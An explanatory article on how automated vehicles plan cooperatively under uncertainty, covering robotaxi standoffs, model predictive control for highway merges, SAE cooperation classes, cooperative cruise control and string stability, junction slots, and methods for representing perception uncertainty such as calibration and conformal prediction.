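# Cooperative planning among automated vehicles under uncertainty

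## What cooperative planning between vehicles is

Cooperative planning means that several automated vehicles choose their movements together, using information or agreements that they exchange. An automated vehicle is one that software drives for at least part of a trip. Without cooperation, it has to predict from its sensors what everyone nearby will do. Cooperating vehicles can send each other some of this information by radio, and can sometimes agree on which goes first. Typical uses are merging onto a highway, crossing a junction without signals, and driving in a platoon, a group of vehicles that follow a leader at short, coordinated gaps. Engineers hope cooperation will make traffic smoother and reduce collisions. It is difficult because sensors are imperfect, other drivers are hard to predict, and radio messages can be lost or forged.

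### Three robotaxis on a narrow street

A video that circulated in late October 2026 shows three driverless taxis, a Waymo, a Tesla Cybercab and an Amazon-owned Zoox, blocking one another. *First Robotaxi Triell* (Herger, 2026) includes the video and credits it to amused pedestrians, but gives no city or cause. A fuller account, *无人驾驶名场面！CyberCab、Zoox、Waymo三车堵在一条路上 谁也不让谁* (2026), which a user posted on the Chinese news portal Phoenix (凤凰网), places the scene on a narrow street in Austin, Texas, with parked cars along both sides. According to the post, the Waymo and the Zoox met head-on and the Cybercab got stuck with them. The person filming said that the Waymo kept creeping forward while the Cybercab tried to back up to make room, and that all three were still stuck after several rounds of this. Neither account includes comment from the companies or describes how the standoff ended.

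The post on 凤凰网 blames software that cannot negotiate right of way with another company's software. That is plausible, but a video filmed from the pavement cannot establish it. The scene does illustrate a problem with more than one good answer, since the street would have cleared whether the Waymo or the Cybercab went first. Neither gets through if both advance, or if both back off and then advance again. Human drivers usually break the tie with a wave or a look. Vehicles that plan separately can only interpret each other's movements, and a car that rolls back half a meter may be yielding or may just be repositioning.

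Automated vehicles can get in each other's way even when they share an operator. Hoodline's *Robotaxi Showdown Traps Drivers on Quiet San Francisco Block* (2025) reported that three Waymos jammed a San Francisco street in December 2025, boxing in residents and leaving other drivers queuing behind. According to Carscoops, two of the cars made contact, and a Waymo employee had to come and clear the scene manually. IBTimes UK's *Waymo Robotaxis Trigger Traffic Jam on San Francisco Street* reported that Waymo called the episode a learning opportunity.

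A second Austin case, in early November 2026, had a clearer cause. A passenger in a Cybercab posted that a Waymo had turned right at a light into the wrong lane and stopped nose to nose with the Cybercab, just as another Waymo pulled up behind. *Wrong-lane Waymo leaves Tesla Cybercab sandwiched between two Waymos in Austin* (Alvarez, 2026) reproduced the passenger's photographs, which show the Cybercab boxed in. The Cybercab therefore could not back up. The sensors of the Waymo in front may or may not have detected this, but a short radio message would have conveyed it.

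Such meetings are likely to become more common. According to the chronology on 凤凰网, Waymo has sold rides in Austin since March 2025, Zoox put its first vehicles there in March 2026, and Tesla opened the Cybercab to the public that September. Tesla's fleet has grown quickly. Alvarez put the number of its registered robotaxis in Texas above 1,000 in late October, and Lambert (2026), in *Musk declares Tesla Robotaxi win over Waymo*, reported that in one week they covered more miles in Austin than Waymo's.

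### How one vehicle plans

Engineers usually divide driving software into four stages. Perception turns readings from cameras, radar and lidar (a laser rangefinder) into a list of objects with positions, sizes and speeds. Prediction estimates where each object will go over the next few seconds. Planning picks a trajectory, which is a path with a time attached to each point. Control converts the trajectory into steering, braking and acceleration. The cycle repeats many times a second. Some newer systems combine several stages into a single neural network, which still has to do all four jobs in some form.

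A highway merge is a convenient test case. The ego vehicle, the one whose planning is under discussion, is on an entry ramp with 150 meters left. In the lane beside it, a leader and a follower are both driving at 25 meters per second (90 km/h), with a 40-meter gap between them. The ego vehicle is moving at the same speed, 8 meters behind the middle of that gap. It has to make up the 8 meters and then match the traffic's speed again.

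Model predictive control, or MPC, is a common way of planning this. The planner uses a simple model of motion to find the best trajectory over a short horizon, carries out only the first step, takes new measurements and solves again. Suppose that the horizon is four seconds, in steps of one second, and that "best" means the gentlest peak acceleration that brings the ego vehicle level with the middle of the gap at the traffic's speed. In each step the vehicle gains its current relative speed plus half its acceleration, in meters. The answer is to speed up at 2 m/s² for two seconds and slow down at the same rate for two:

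| Time | Acceleration over the next second | Distance still to make up | Speed relative to traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | +2 m/s² | 8 m | 0 m/s |
| 1 s | +2 m/s² | 7 m | 2 m/s |
| 2 s | −2 m/s² | 4 m | 4 m/s |
| 3 s | −2 m/s² | 1 m | 2 m/s |
| 4 s | (end of plan) | 0 m | 0 m/s |

The vehicle carries out only the first row. Suppose that after one second a better sensor reading puts the middle of the gap 4 meters ahead instead of the predicted 7. The first estimate was 3 meters off, so the old plan would overshoot by that much. The planner solves again with the new figures, and the best course is now to slow gently, at 0.5 m/s², for the next four seconds. Re-solving lets MPC correct for unforeseen errors, provided they show up in time. A practical planner works in steps of a fraction of a second and adds limits on acceleration and on the distance to other vehicles.

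Cooperation adds radio communication, generally called V2X, between a vehicle and other vehicles, roadside equipment or other road users. Radio can reach past a truck or noise barrier that blocks every camera, and it can carry information that no camera can record, such as a plan. Platoons depend on both properties. Without a message, a following vehicle can react only once its sensors detect that the vehicle ahead is slowing. If the leader transmits its braking command, every follower can begin to brake at nearly the same moment, so the gaps can be shorter for the same margin of safety.

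### Four classes of cooperation

SAE International, which also wrote the levels of driving automation, classifies what vehicles and infrastructure may share in the current edition of J3216, *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Cooperative Driving Automation* (2025). The first class is state, such as a vehicle's position or a signal's phase. The second is intent, such as a planned trajectory or a signal's timing. The third is the search for agreement on a plan, such as a coordinated merge, and the fourth covers commands. The taxonomy is independent of any particular radio protocol, so message formats and the steps of a negotiation are defined elsewhere.

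Status sharing is the most limited of the four. FAME's *Status-sharing cooperation* (2025), an entry in an EU-funded glossary that follows the 2021 edition of J3216, summarizes it as "Here I am, and here is what I see." In the merge, the follower broadcasts its own speed and that of the leader, so the ego vehicle can find the gap before either car comes into view. These messages do not indicate whether the follower will leave the gap open. The sender need not be automated. It can be a human-driven car, a pedestrian with a suitable device, or a roadside unit that reports someone approaching a crosswalk.

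With intent sharing, the follower broadcasts its planned trajectory, such as staying in its lane at 25 meters per second for the next five seconds. The ego vehicle no longer has to infer this plan from small changes in speed. However, the follower is not committed to this trajectory. If the leader brakes, the follower will replan, and the trajectory it sent will be out of date.

Agreement seeking goes further, in that specific vehicles communicate to try to change what each one plans. FAME's *Agreement-seeking cooperation* (2025) also requires the participants to have the ability and authority to agree. The ego vehicle, while still well back on the ramp, asks the follower to make room, and the follower accepts or declines. If it accepts and drives 2 meters per second slower than the leader for ten seconds, the gap grows from 40 to 60 meters. A five-meter car centered in that gap has 27.5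 meters both in front and behind, or 1.1 seconds at traffic speed, compared with 17.5 meters, or 0.7 seconds, in the original gap.

In prescriptive cooperation, vehicles follow orders. A traffic authority that controls the merge, for example, could instruct the follower to slow down, and the follower would comply whether or not the delay benefited it. FAME's *Prescriptive cooperation* bases this on a prior understanding that vehicles will obey certain commands in certain circumstances, and names transport authorities and fleet operations centers as the likely senders. In the standoffs above, Waymo's operations center could in principle have directed the three Waymos on the San Francisco street. It has no such power over a Cybercab or a Zoox, so an order to all three companies' vehicles in Austin would have had to come from a public authority or under a prior arrangement among the companies.

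SAE cautions that nothing in its taxonomy should suggest that automated driving needs cooperation to be safe. Many cars on any highway will have no compatible radio, and those that do will sometimes be out of contact, so the ego vehicle must be able to merge, or decline to merge, without help. Cooperation can then justify a smoother or quicker maneuver than the vehicle would attempt alone.

### Four uncertainties, and how one feeds the next

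The merge involves four kinds of uncertainty. Perception uncertainty concerns what is there and how it is moving. Intent uncertainty concerns what another road user is about to do, such as yield or hold its speed. Motion uncertainty remains even when the intent is clear, because a loaded truck on a wet road slows less quickly than its driver wants, and the ego vehicle's brakes and tires do not follow commands exactly. Communication uncertainty concerns whether a message arrived, how old it is and whether its contents are true.

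The stages of the driving software run in sequence, so an early error affects every later stage. In the merge example, the follower is still driving at 25 meters per second, but the ego vehicle's radar might measure 23. This small error makes the follower appear to be falling back from its leader to make room, so the prediction stage assigns a high probability to "yielding" and predicts that the gap will widen from 40 meters to 50 over five seconds. The planner aims for the middle of a 50-meter gap, where it expects 22.5 meters, or about a second, between the ego vehicle's rear bumper and the follower. Because the gap actually stays at 40 meters, the distance will be 12.5 meters, or half a second. If the ramp is wet and the ego vehicle ends up 2 meters farther back than planned, 10.5 meters remain.

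When the ego vehicle announces a merge, the follower either slows down or objects if it receives the message. If the message is lost, the follower continues at 25 meters per second, and its sensors detect the merge only when the ego vehicle starts to cross the line. The ego vehicle receives no objection, but it cannot tell whether the follower has no radio, never received the message, or sent a refusal that was lost. A planner that treats this silence as consent will wrongly conclude that the follower intends to yield.

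Cooperation also lets one vehicle's errors spread to others. In one of FAME's examples of status sharing, a vehicle broadcasts the speed of the car in front of it as well as its own. If the ego vehicle likewise broadcast its faulty reading of the follower, every vehicle that trusted the broadcast would adopt the error, including some whose sensors had a worse view and could not check it.

### What more information can settle

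More data can reduce some of this uncertainty. If each radar reading of the follower's speed has an independent random error of about 1 meter per second, averaging 16 readings reduces the error to about 0.25 meters per second. Averaging does not correct a radar that consistently reads low. If a noise barrier hides the follower from the ego vehicle, one status message can supply the missing information.

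Other uncertainty exists because a decision has not been made yet. A human follower may not have decided whether to let the ego vehicle in, for example, so no sensor can detect the answer. The Austin standoff had a version of this problem if the person filming described it correctly, because the Cybercab's next move depended on the Waymo's and vice versa. Longer observation by either vehicle might not have resolved it. Agreement seeking addresses this kind of uncertainty by getting the decision made early and reported, so that vehicles can plan around it. It does not help predict events outside the agreement, such as a deer running out in front of the leader a second later.

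A vehicle that must commit within two seconds cannot wait ten seconds for data that would resolve its uncertainty. From 25 meters per second, comfortable braking at 3 m/s² takes 104 meters, so with 150 meters of ramp left the ego vehicle has 46 meters, or about 1.8 seconds, before it can no longer stop comfortably short of the end. Hard braking at 6 m/s² on a dry surface extends this limit to just under four seconds. After that, even an accurate reply from the follower comes too late for the vehicle to stop before the ramp ends. The planner has to choose with whatever uncertainty remains at the deadline, so it needs a measure of that uncertainty and a fallback, a safe course that does not depend on the reply.

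## How cooperation is meant to improve traffic flow and safety

An automated vehicle must be able to drive without help, so cooperation is worthwhile only if it makes traffic faster, smoother or safer than it would be if each vehicle relied on its own sensors. Engineers hope to achieve this through closer following, damping of speed waves, reserved time slots at junctions, gaps for merging vehicles, and warnings of hazards that are out of sight. Real vehicles have demonstrated close following and wave damping. The evidence for the other methods comes mostly from simulation and calculation.

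### Closer following

Adaptive cruise control, which most new car models offer, uses radar or lidar to keep a set time gap to the vehicle ahead. Cooperative cruise control adds a radio link that sends the follower the commanded speed or acceleration of the vehicle ahead. According to *Using Cooperative Adaptive Cruise Control (CACC) to Form High-Performance Vehicle Streams* (Liu, Xiao and colleagues, 2018), this could cut the average gap from about 1.4 seconds with human drivers to roughly 0.7. The cars road-tested in *Cooperative Adaptive Cruise Control in Real Traffic Situations* (Milanés, Shladover and colleagues, 2014) had a shortest gap setting of 0.6 seconds. However, the minimum safe gap depends on brakes and delays, which the section on safety checks covers.

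The capacity of a lane follows from the gap. Each vehicle takes up a point on the road for the time gap h, plus the L/v seconds that its own length L needs to pass at speed v. The number of vehicles that can pass in an hour is therefore

q = 3600 / (h + L/v)

At 30 meters per second (108 km/h), a 4.5-meter car takes 0.15 seconds to pass a fixed point. About 2,320 vehicles an hour can pass with a gap of 1.4 seconds between them, and 4,800 with a gap of 0.6 seconds. *Multi-agent DRL-based Lane Change Decision Model for Cooperative Platooning in Mixed Traffic* (2026) uses the same formula, written with distances instead of times.

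Capacity doubles only if every vehicle has the system. Suppose a share p of vehicles has it, the vehicles drive in random order, and a short gap is possible only when both the follower and the vehicle ahead have it. The chance of that is p², so the average gap is 1.4 − 0.8p² seconds. With p = 0.2, one gap in 25 is short and capacity rises by about 2%. With p = 0.5, one gap in four is short and capacity rises by about 15%.

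Liu and colleagues tested this pattern with two traffic simulators, one from the University of California's PATH program and one from Delft, called MOTUS. They calibrated both on a 13-mile stretch of freeway near Sacramento, and then measured capacity on a simpler four-lane road:

| Share of vehicles with the system | Gain by the formula | Gain in PATH's simulation | Gain in MOTUS |
|---|---|---|---|
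| 20% | 2% | 4% | 5% |
| 40% | 9% | 14% | 11% |
| 60% | 23% | 28% | 23% |
| 80% | 49% | 47% | 46% |
| 100% | 107% | 63% | 80% |

The formula overestimates capacity at 100% adoption because it ignores lane changes and doesn't limit the length of a platoon. In the simulations, a platoon had at most ten cars, with 1.5 seconds between platoons. The figures for full adoption are also the least certain. PATH's model gave 3,465 vehicles an hour per lane and MOTUS gave 3,824, partly because MOTUS used shorter cars, while the abstract of the same report gives 3,080. In all of these calculations, most of the gain comes at high levels of adoption.

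Some of this gain can be achieved earlier. If human-driven cars carry a simple transmitter, a car with cooperative cruise control can follow any of them closely, and p replaces p² in the formula. At p = 0.2, the gain then rises from 2% to more than 11%. In PATH's simulation, the same measure raised it from 4% to 8%. Equipped vehicles can also be brought together. *Traffic Flow Impacts of Converting an HOV Lane* (Xiao, Wang and van Arem, 2020) considered giving them a dedicated lane, since the benefits are marginal when they are few and scattered. A more recent simulation, *Formation and Investigation of Cooperative Platooning at the Early Stage* (2025), used a controller that can also form platoons in mixed traffic. With a tenth of vehicles connected, the controller raised the use of cooperative platooning from 9.5% to 18.2%.

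### Damping speed waves

Small changes in speed can grow as they travel back along a line of cars. One driver brakes slightly, the next reacts late and has to brake harder, and farther back the traffic stops. *Understanding Collective Stability of ACC Systems* (Korbmacher, Khound and Tordeux, 2025) describes a 2008 experiment in which 22 cars driving around a closed track fell into a jam without any bottleneck or outside disturbance.

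A line of vehicles is string stable if disturbances do not grow as they pass from one vehicle to the next. Milanés and colleagues write the condition as

|X_i(s) / X_{i−1}(s)| ≤ 1

for every vehicle i behind the first, where X_i describes the motion of vehicle i. The condition has to hold at every frequency, for slow surges as well as quick jabs of the brake. If the ratio is 1.1, a disturbance nearly doubles over seven vehicles.

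Korbmacher and colleagues also give a condition for string stability that shows which settings matter. Near a steady speed, a vehicle's acceleration rises by a for each extra meter of gap, changes by b for each extra meter per second of its own speed, and rises by c for each extra meter per second of the speed of the vehicle ahead. In a simple model without delays, the line of vehicles is string stable if a > 0, b < 0 and b² − c² ≥ 2a.

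For a controller that holds a constant time gap T, steady driving requires aT + b + c = 0. Substituting this into the condition gives aT² + 2cT ≥ 2. With a = 1, a gap of 1.4 seconds needs a c of only about 0.01, so the vehicle can almost ignore the speed of the one ahead. A gap of 0.6 seconds needs a c of about 1.4. Close following therefore depends on a strong and prompt response to the motion of the vehicle ahead, which a radio link reports soonest. Delays in real sensors, engines and brakes make the requirement stricter.

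Commercial adaptive cruise control is often string unstable, meaning that speed changes grow from one vehicle to the next. Korbmacher and colleagues cite a 2020 study that tested seven car models over more than 1,200 miles and found every model string unstable at every setting. In a line of eight vehicles, a speed change of 6 mph grew to 19 mph, increasing by about 18% from each vehicle to the next. The last car slowed so much that its cruise control could no longer operate. Korbmacher and colleagues attribute the instability to manufacturers' preference for a smooth ride, which makes the systems slow to respond.

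The clearest road comparison is still the one by Milanés and colleagues. They drove four identical production cars on a public highway, with the first car repeating a programmed series of speed changes between 25.5 and 29.5 meters per second. With the factory cruise control set to a 1.1-second gap, the fourth car was still accelerating when the leader began to brake, and it then braked at 0.3 g compared with the leader's 0.1 g. With cooperative cruise control set to a 0.6-second gap, the fourth car braked less hard than the leader, even though the gaps were little more than half as long. The test involved only four cars and gentle maneuvers, and almost no messages were lost.

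Later systems have reached shorter gaps. *Cooperative Adaptive Cruise Control with Constant Distance Gaps for Retrofitted Legacy Vehicles* (Massow, Crisostomi and colleagues, 2026) puts the shortest time gap in experiments with non-identical real vehicles at 0.3 seconds. Simulation suggests that gaps cannot get much shorter. In *An Energy-Efficient Lyapunov-Based Cooperative Adaptive Cruise Controller for Electric Vehicles* (2026), a simulated line of vehicles was stable at gaps above 0.4 seconds, but disturbances grew at 0.2 seconds.

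Automated vehicles can sometimes damp stop-and-go waves without radio. Stern, Cui and colleagues (2017), in *Dissipation of stop-and-go waves via control of autonomous vehicles*, showed on a circular track that one automated car among about twenty could damp the waves. Hayat, Alanqary and colleagues (2023), in *Traffic smoothing using explicit local controllers*, found a similar effect in dense traffic on Interstate 24 near Nashville, where a single vehicle in one of four lanes reduced the swings in speed as part of an experiment with 100 vehicles. Radio can improve on such methods by alerting the ego vehicle to a slowdown well before it arrives, so that the vehicle can ease off sooner.

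Ji, Gloudemans and colleagues (2026), in *Emission reduction potential of freeway stop-and-go wave smoothing*, list field tests in which smoothing cut carbon dioxide emissions by 12 to 20%. From nine weeks of data on Interstate 24, they calculate a potential saving of about 10 to 14% for passenger cars and roughly twice that for trucks. These figures are an upper bound because they assume drivers could smooth every trip. The calculation also allows a vehicle to fall up to 0.1 miles (160 meters) behind its original position to absorb a wave. Wave smoothing therefore uses road space that closer following is meant to save, and other drivers tend to cut into long gaps.

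### Slots at junctions

When a traffic light turns green, queued drivers usually wait for the car ahead to move off before they follow. If the whole queue pulled away together and kept its standstill spacing, more cars would get through on each green. Massow and colleagues tested the basic maneuver on a former airfield in Berlin. A diesel car followed another car at about 3 meters while both accelerated from rest to around 30 km/h. The researchers recorded no critical situation in several hundred trials, although the drivers found the distance uncomfortable at first.

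A fixed distance like this is not string stable when each car receives messages only from the one ahead, so platoon length has to be limited. In the airfield tests, the follower's peak acceleration command exceeded the leader's by 3 to 8%, depending on how the team tuned the controller. Massow and colleagues estimate from this that 7 to 17 cars could start together before the last one had to accelerate uncomfortably hard. When a different lead car pulled away more sharply, the excess rose to between 10 and 16%. At 15%, the same formula gives a limit of four cars. No trial included more than one follower, so these platoon lengths are extrapolations.

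The gain in junction capacity comes from simulation. US DOT's *California study finds cooperative adaptive cruise control reduced headways* (2018) summarizes a simulation in which the time between successive vehicles fell from 2.05 to 0.80 seconds and flow rose from 1,400 to 3,000 vehicles an hour. There has also been some testing on real streets. In *Cooperative adaptive cruise control and intelligent traffic signal interaction*, for example, Calvert and van Arem (2020) ran platoons through signals on a suburban road.

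Junction reservation goes further and replaces the traffic signal. Each approaching vehicle requests a time slot in the part of the junction it will cross, and either a controller or the vehicles themselves ensure that conflicting slots don't overlap. Suppose two single-lane roads cross in a square 4 meters wide. A 4.5-meter car traveling at 15 meters per second (54 km/h) occupies the square for 0.57 seconds. If cars from the two roads alternate, with half a second between one car leaving the square and the next entering, about 3,375 can cross in an hour. A signal that passes one car every two seconds, and loses ten seconds of each minute while the lights change, handles 1,500 an hour.

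That advantage depends on cars reaching the intersection on time. A half-second margin is 7.5 meters at this speed, and poor position estimates, slippery roads or late messages can use it up. If the margin has to be 1.5 seconds, capacity drops to about 1,740 cars an hour, only slightly more than the signal handles. Pedestrians, cyclists and drivers without the system also need a way across.

Research on reservation and similar forms of coordination has mostly assumed good conditions. *On the Traffic Impacts of Optimally Controlled Connected and Automated Vehicles* (Zhao, Malikopoulos and Rios-Torres, 2019) compared a simulated network of coordinated vehicles with one of human drivers and reported "radically improved roadway capacity." That improvement is an upper bound for streets where only some vehicles can reserve a slot.

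### Room to merge

The US Federal Highway Administration's planning document *Detailed Concept of Operations* (2020) draws on about 160 possible situations for cooperative driving and develops four of them first, including merging onto a highway.

Opening a gap early lets everyone slow gently, whereas a late merge can force hard braking and start a speed wave. The cars behind the gap still lose some time. In the earlier merge, the follower lost 20 meters by making room, or 0.8 seconds at traffic speed, and any car close behind it lost about the same. In Liu and colleagues' simulations, traffic from an on-ramp cut freeway capacity by up to 13%, which suggests how much smoother merging might recover. The actual recovery also depends on how often other vehicles agree to make room, which a later section covers along with negotiation methods.

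Close following can make merging harder. Liu and colleagues found that a lane carried 3,465 vehicles an hour past a ramp when platoons had at most 15 cars, but 2,824 when they had up to 25, because merging drivers could not find a gap and forced their way in. In both cases, every vehicle used cooperative cruise control and platoons were one second apart. The best platoon length is therefore shorter near a ramp than the capacity formula alone suggests.

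In a road test by Milanés and colleagues, a car without the system cut into a two-car platoon, and the follower's gap fell from 1.1 to 0.42 seconds. The follower detected the car with lidar and restored its gap without braking harder than 0.2 g, which they treat as the limit of comfort. It reacted only after the car had merged, but could have opened the gap beforehand if the car had sent a request.

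### Hazards out of sight

A radio warning can reach a vehicle before the hazard comes into view. Suppose the ego vehicle approaches a bend at 25 meters per second, and a stopped car beyond the bend is visible only from 50 meters. After half a second to react, braking at 6 m/s² still leaves the ego vehicle moving at about 13 meters per second (48 km/h) when it hits the stopped car. If the stopped car's warning reaches the ego vehicle 200 meters away, braking at 1.7 m/s² is enough to avoid the collision.

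A cautious planner could avoid this crash without radio by entering the bend at about 21.7 meters per second, the highest speed at which it can stop within the distance it can see. It should do so even if no warning arrives, since the stopped car may have no transmitter. A warning then adds a second layer of protection and allows gentler braking, which makes a following vehicle less likely to hit the ego vehicle from behind.

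### What is left for cooperation to add

The main objection to this case for cooperation is that automated vehicles already seem to be much safer than human drivers without it. In a September 24 post, Waymo (2026) estimated that its vehicles had prevented 841 injury crashes over 270 million driverless miles. Its safety page gives this as 82% fewer injury crashes than the benchmark for human drivers. An independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, reported in TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026), found that Waymo's robotaxis had 1.28 crashes per million miles over about 50 million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers.

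These results leave fewer crashes for cooperation to prevent. If the 841 avoided crashes are 82% of the human benchmark, Waymo's vehicles still had about 185 injury crashes, or 0.7 per million miles. If radio communication could have prevented a tenth of those, it would have avoided 18 or 19 crashes over 270 million miles, a real benefit but a small one compared with the reduction Waymo reports from its own sensors and software. Crediting cooperation with the whole difference between automated and human driving would count that reduction twice.

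There is still a case for cooperation, because better sensors do not let a vehicle see through a truck. Some of the remaining crashes may involve hazards that no onboard sensor could have detected in time, though the headline percentages do not show how many. The percentages also provide little evidence about highways, where much of the research on cooperative cruise control is focused, because the human benchmarks on an earlier version of Waymo's safety page were for surface streets.

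Crash rates also do not measure delay. A standoff like the one in Austin can block a street without injuring anyone. The Federal Highway Administration's four priority situations include a similar problem, in which automated vehicles have to take turns through a work zone with one lane for both directions. Using messages to agree on who goes first could help there even if every vehicle is already very safe.

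Automation without cooperation may not improve capacity. Liu and colleagues cite earlier simulations in which ordinary adaptive cruise control had little effect on lane capacity, even when most vehicles used it. They also note that a line of such vehicles could reduce capacity by amplifying disturbances. Cooperative cruise control is more likely to increase capacity, but only once many vehicles on the same road have compatible systems. If they make up 1% of traffic in random order, just one gap in 10,000 will be between two of them and can be short. Robotaxi companies could benefit much sooner from cooperation to break deadlocks, which takes only two vehicles that can understand each other.

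## How uncertainty about what vehicles see is represented

Any entry in the planner's list of detected objects can be wrong. In the merge described earlier, a small error in the follower's measured speed made the gap look as if it would widen. The planner could have allowed for this if the perception stage had also passed on how large its speed errors tend to be. Other kinds of error need other measures:

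| Error | Example in the merge | Suitable representation |
|---|---|---|
| False object | A reflection off the noise barrier registers as a car | Existence probability |
| Missed object | The camera overlooks a motorcycle at dusk | Occupancy map, plus a miss rate measured in similar conditions |
| Misplaced box | The follower is a meter closer than its box | Covariance matrix or set of possible positions |
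| Wrong speed | The radar reads 23 m/s instead of 25 | Covariance matrix that includes speed |
| Hidden area | The barrier conceals part of the lane | Occupancy map or set of possible states |

An existence probability is the chance that a detection corresponds to a real object. Detectors instead output a confidence score from 0 to 1, which may not match this probability. An occupancy map divides the road into small cells and gives each one a probability of being occupied, so it also covers places where the detector found nothing. A set of possible states has hard limits instead of probabilities. For example, it might include every position from 10 to 14 meters behind the ego vehicle at any speed up to 30 meters per second.

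A covariance matrix describes errors in quantities such as position and speed. Its diagonal entries are the variances of the errors (the squares of their standard deviations), and the other entries are covariances, which measure how pairs of errors vary together. Suppose the standard deviation is 1 meter for the follower's position and 0.5 meters per second for its speed. If the two errors are unrelated, the position predicted for four seconds later has a standard deviation of √(1 + 4² × 0.25) = 2.2 meters. If the position estimate tends to be too far forward when the speed estimate is too high, with a covariance of 0.4, the standard deviation is √(1 + 2 × 4 × 0.4 + 4² × 0.25) = 2.9 meters.

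### Calibration

Confidence scores are calibrated if they match how often the detector is right. *Towards Reliable Detection of Empty Space* (2025) gives the example of 100 predictions with a confidence of 70% each, of which 70 should be correct. The invented detector below is overconfident:

| Average score | Detections | Correct | Share correct | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 400 | 340 | 0.85 | 0.10 |
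| 0.75 | 300 | 180 | 0.60 | 0.15 |
| 0.50 | 200 | 90 | 0.45 | 0.05 |
| 0.20 | 100 | 20 | 0.20 | 0.00 |

Weighting each gap by its share of the detections gives an expected calibration error of 0.4 × 0.10 + 0.3 × 0.15 + 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.095. A simple fix is to replace each score with the share of detections at that score that were correct on labeled data, so that 0.95 becomes 0.85. Calibration alone does not make a detector useful. Since 630 of the 1,000 detections are correct, a detector that scored them all 0.63 would be perfectly calibrated, but its scores would not distinguish a real car from a reflection.

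Recalibration also tends to become less effective when conditions change. *Query2Uncertainty* (Beemelmanns, Nekrasov and colleagues, 2026) tested a lidar detector on nuScenes, a collection of recorded city driving. The detector's calibration error was 15.5%, and recalibrating each class of object separately cut this to 1.9%. On artificially degraded versions of the same recordings, the recalibrated scores had an error of 7.1%. The paper's own method, which adjusts the scores of objects that look unlike the training data, reduced that error only to 6.8%.

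Even a calibrated score does not put a useful limit on position error. The nuScenes benchmark counts a detection as correct if its center lies within 2 meters of the real object's center. A calibrated score of 0.95 therefore means a 95% chance that the error is below 2 meters, but it does not distinguish an error of 0.1 meters from one of 1.9 meters. If a car is in the middle of a 3.5-meter lane, a sideways error of 1.9 meters puts its detected center outside the lane.

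Some detectors therefore also estimate a variance for each box, which needs its own calibration. *Not All Uncertainty Matters* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared such estimates with actual errors on KITTI, an older set of driving recordings. Error was measured from 0, for a box that exactly matches the real one when viewed from above, to 1, for no overlap. The average error was 0.129 in the group of boxes with the lowest predicted uncertainty and 0.488 in the group with the highest. For individual boxes, the correlation between predicted uncertainty and error was only 0.405. The estimates are good enough to rank objects by difficulty, but a planner should not treat a single estimate as the likely error of its box.

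### Objects that the detector misses

Scores and variances exist only for objects that the detector has found. Detectors discard any box whose score falls below a threshold, so the choice of threshold determines many of the misses. Taylor, Picón and Dhakal (2026), in *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving*, set a threshold so that a camera detector would miss at most 20% of objects on clear days. At night, the detector missed 28 to 36% with the same threshold. Separate thresholds for night images brought the rate back to 20%, but the detector then raised 43 to 117 false alarms per image.

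A car that braked for every one of those would hardly move. Taylor and colleagues therefore propose starting from the relative cost of the two errors. Suppose that missing an object is λ times as bad as a false alarm, and that a detection has a calibrated probability p of being real. Dropping it costs λp on average and keeping it costs 1 − p, so the detector should keep it whenever

p ≥ 1 / (1 + λ)

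If a miss is 19 times as bad as a false alarm, the detector should keep any detection with at least a 5% chance of being real. Tracking objects from one image to the next can remove some of the false alarms. Lowering the threshold cannot recover an object for which the detector never produced a box.

### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction turns a detector's past errors into a margin with a stated chance of being wide enough. For the distance to a car, it works as follows:

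1. Run the detector on labeled data that it did not train on, and record the size of each error. Suppose there are n = 99 errors.
2. Choose an acceptable failure rate α, such as 10%. Sort the errors and take the one ranked (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. Here that is the 90th smallest, which might be 0.8 meters.
3. Add this margin to both sides of each new estimate. If the detector puts a car 20 meters away, treat it as anywhere from 19.2 to 20.8 meters away.

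The guarantee follows from counting. If the new error is drawn in the same way as the 99 old ones, it is equally likely to take any of the 100 ranks among them. In 90 of those ranks it is no larger than the 90th smallest old error, so the margin is wide enough at least 90% of the time. This holds for any detector and any pattern of errors, provided that the old and new errors are exchangeable, meaning that shuffling them together would not change their probabilities. The guarantee therefore does not extend to snow if the old errors were collected on dry days.

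All four edges of a box in an image must be within their margins. To keep the total failure rate below 10%, each edge can have a failure rate of only 2.5%, which in the example means using the 98th smallest error. Ries, Kassem Sbeyti and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Object Detection with Conformal Prediction*, allowed 10% per edge, which guarantees only 60% coverage for the whole box. On three driving datasets, the enlarged boxes contained 69 to 75% of the real ones, which fits the theory but is far below what a planner would want. In a variant that also allowed for doubt about the object's class, halving the failure rate allowed per edge raised coverage on KITTI to 88% but made the boxes looser.

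A fixed margin is too wide for a nearby car and may be too narrow for a distant one. Ries and colleagues therefore also divided each past error by the detector's uncertainty estimate before ranking the errors, then multiplied the result by the estimate for the new detection. On KITTI, this raised the average overlap between the enlarged and real boxes from 75% to 80% but lowered coverage from 75% to 72%. Coverage was similar on CODA, a dataset the detector had not trained on, but the held-out errors also came from CODA. The experiment therefore did not test what happens when a vehicle enters conditions for which nobody has labeled data.

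The guarantee also holds only on average. Coverage of 90% overall could be 99% for near cars and 60% for far ones. The guarantee averages over possible sets of held-out errors too, but a vehicle uses only one set. *Distribution-Free Probabilistic Environmental Control Barrier Functions with Application to Adaptive Cruise Control* (2026) corrects for this reliance on a single set by raising the quantile by √(ln(1/β) / 2N), where N is the number of held-out errors and β is the acceptable chance that the set is misleading. With 1,000 errors and β = 1%, the vehicle would use the 94.8th percentile instead of the 90th. With 99 errors, the correction is 15 percentage points, which would push the percentile above 100.

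### Areas hidden from view

Conformal margins around bounding boxes don't account for a car hidden behind a truck, because the undetected car has no box. *Towards Reliable Detection of Empty Space* points out that object detectors give no explicit uncertainty for areas outside their detections. Software that treats those areas as safe because no object was detected there will be overconfident.

One cautious alternative is to assume that a hidden area contains the worst vehicle that could plausibly be in it. Suppose the noise barrier hides everything in the main lane more than 30 meters behind the ego vehicle, which is moving at 25 meters per second. A hidden car could be at the edge of the visible stretch, moving at 30 meters per second. In four seconds it could close the gap to 10 meters, so the set of possible positions extends to 10 meters behind the ego vehicle even if the road is empty.

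Another vehicle with a view behind the barrier can shrink this set. If it reports the lane clear to 60 meters back, a hidden car could be no closer than 40 meters after four seconds. The message has to include which areas the sender observed, because a list of detected objects with no cars in that lane could mean either that the sender saw the lane was empty or that it could not see the lane.

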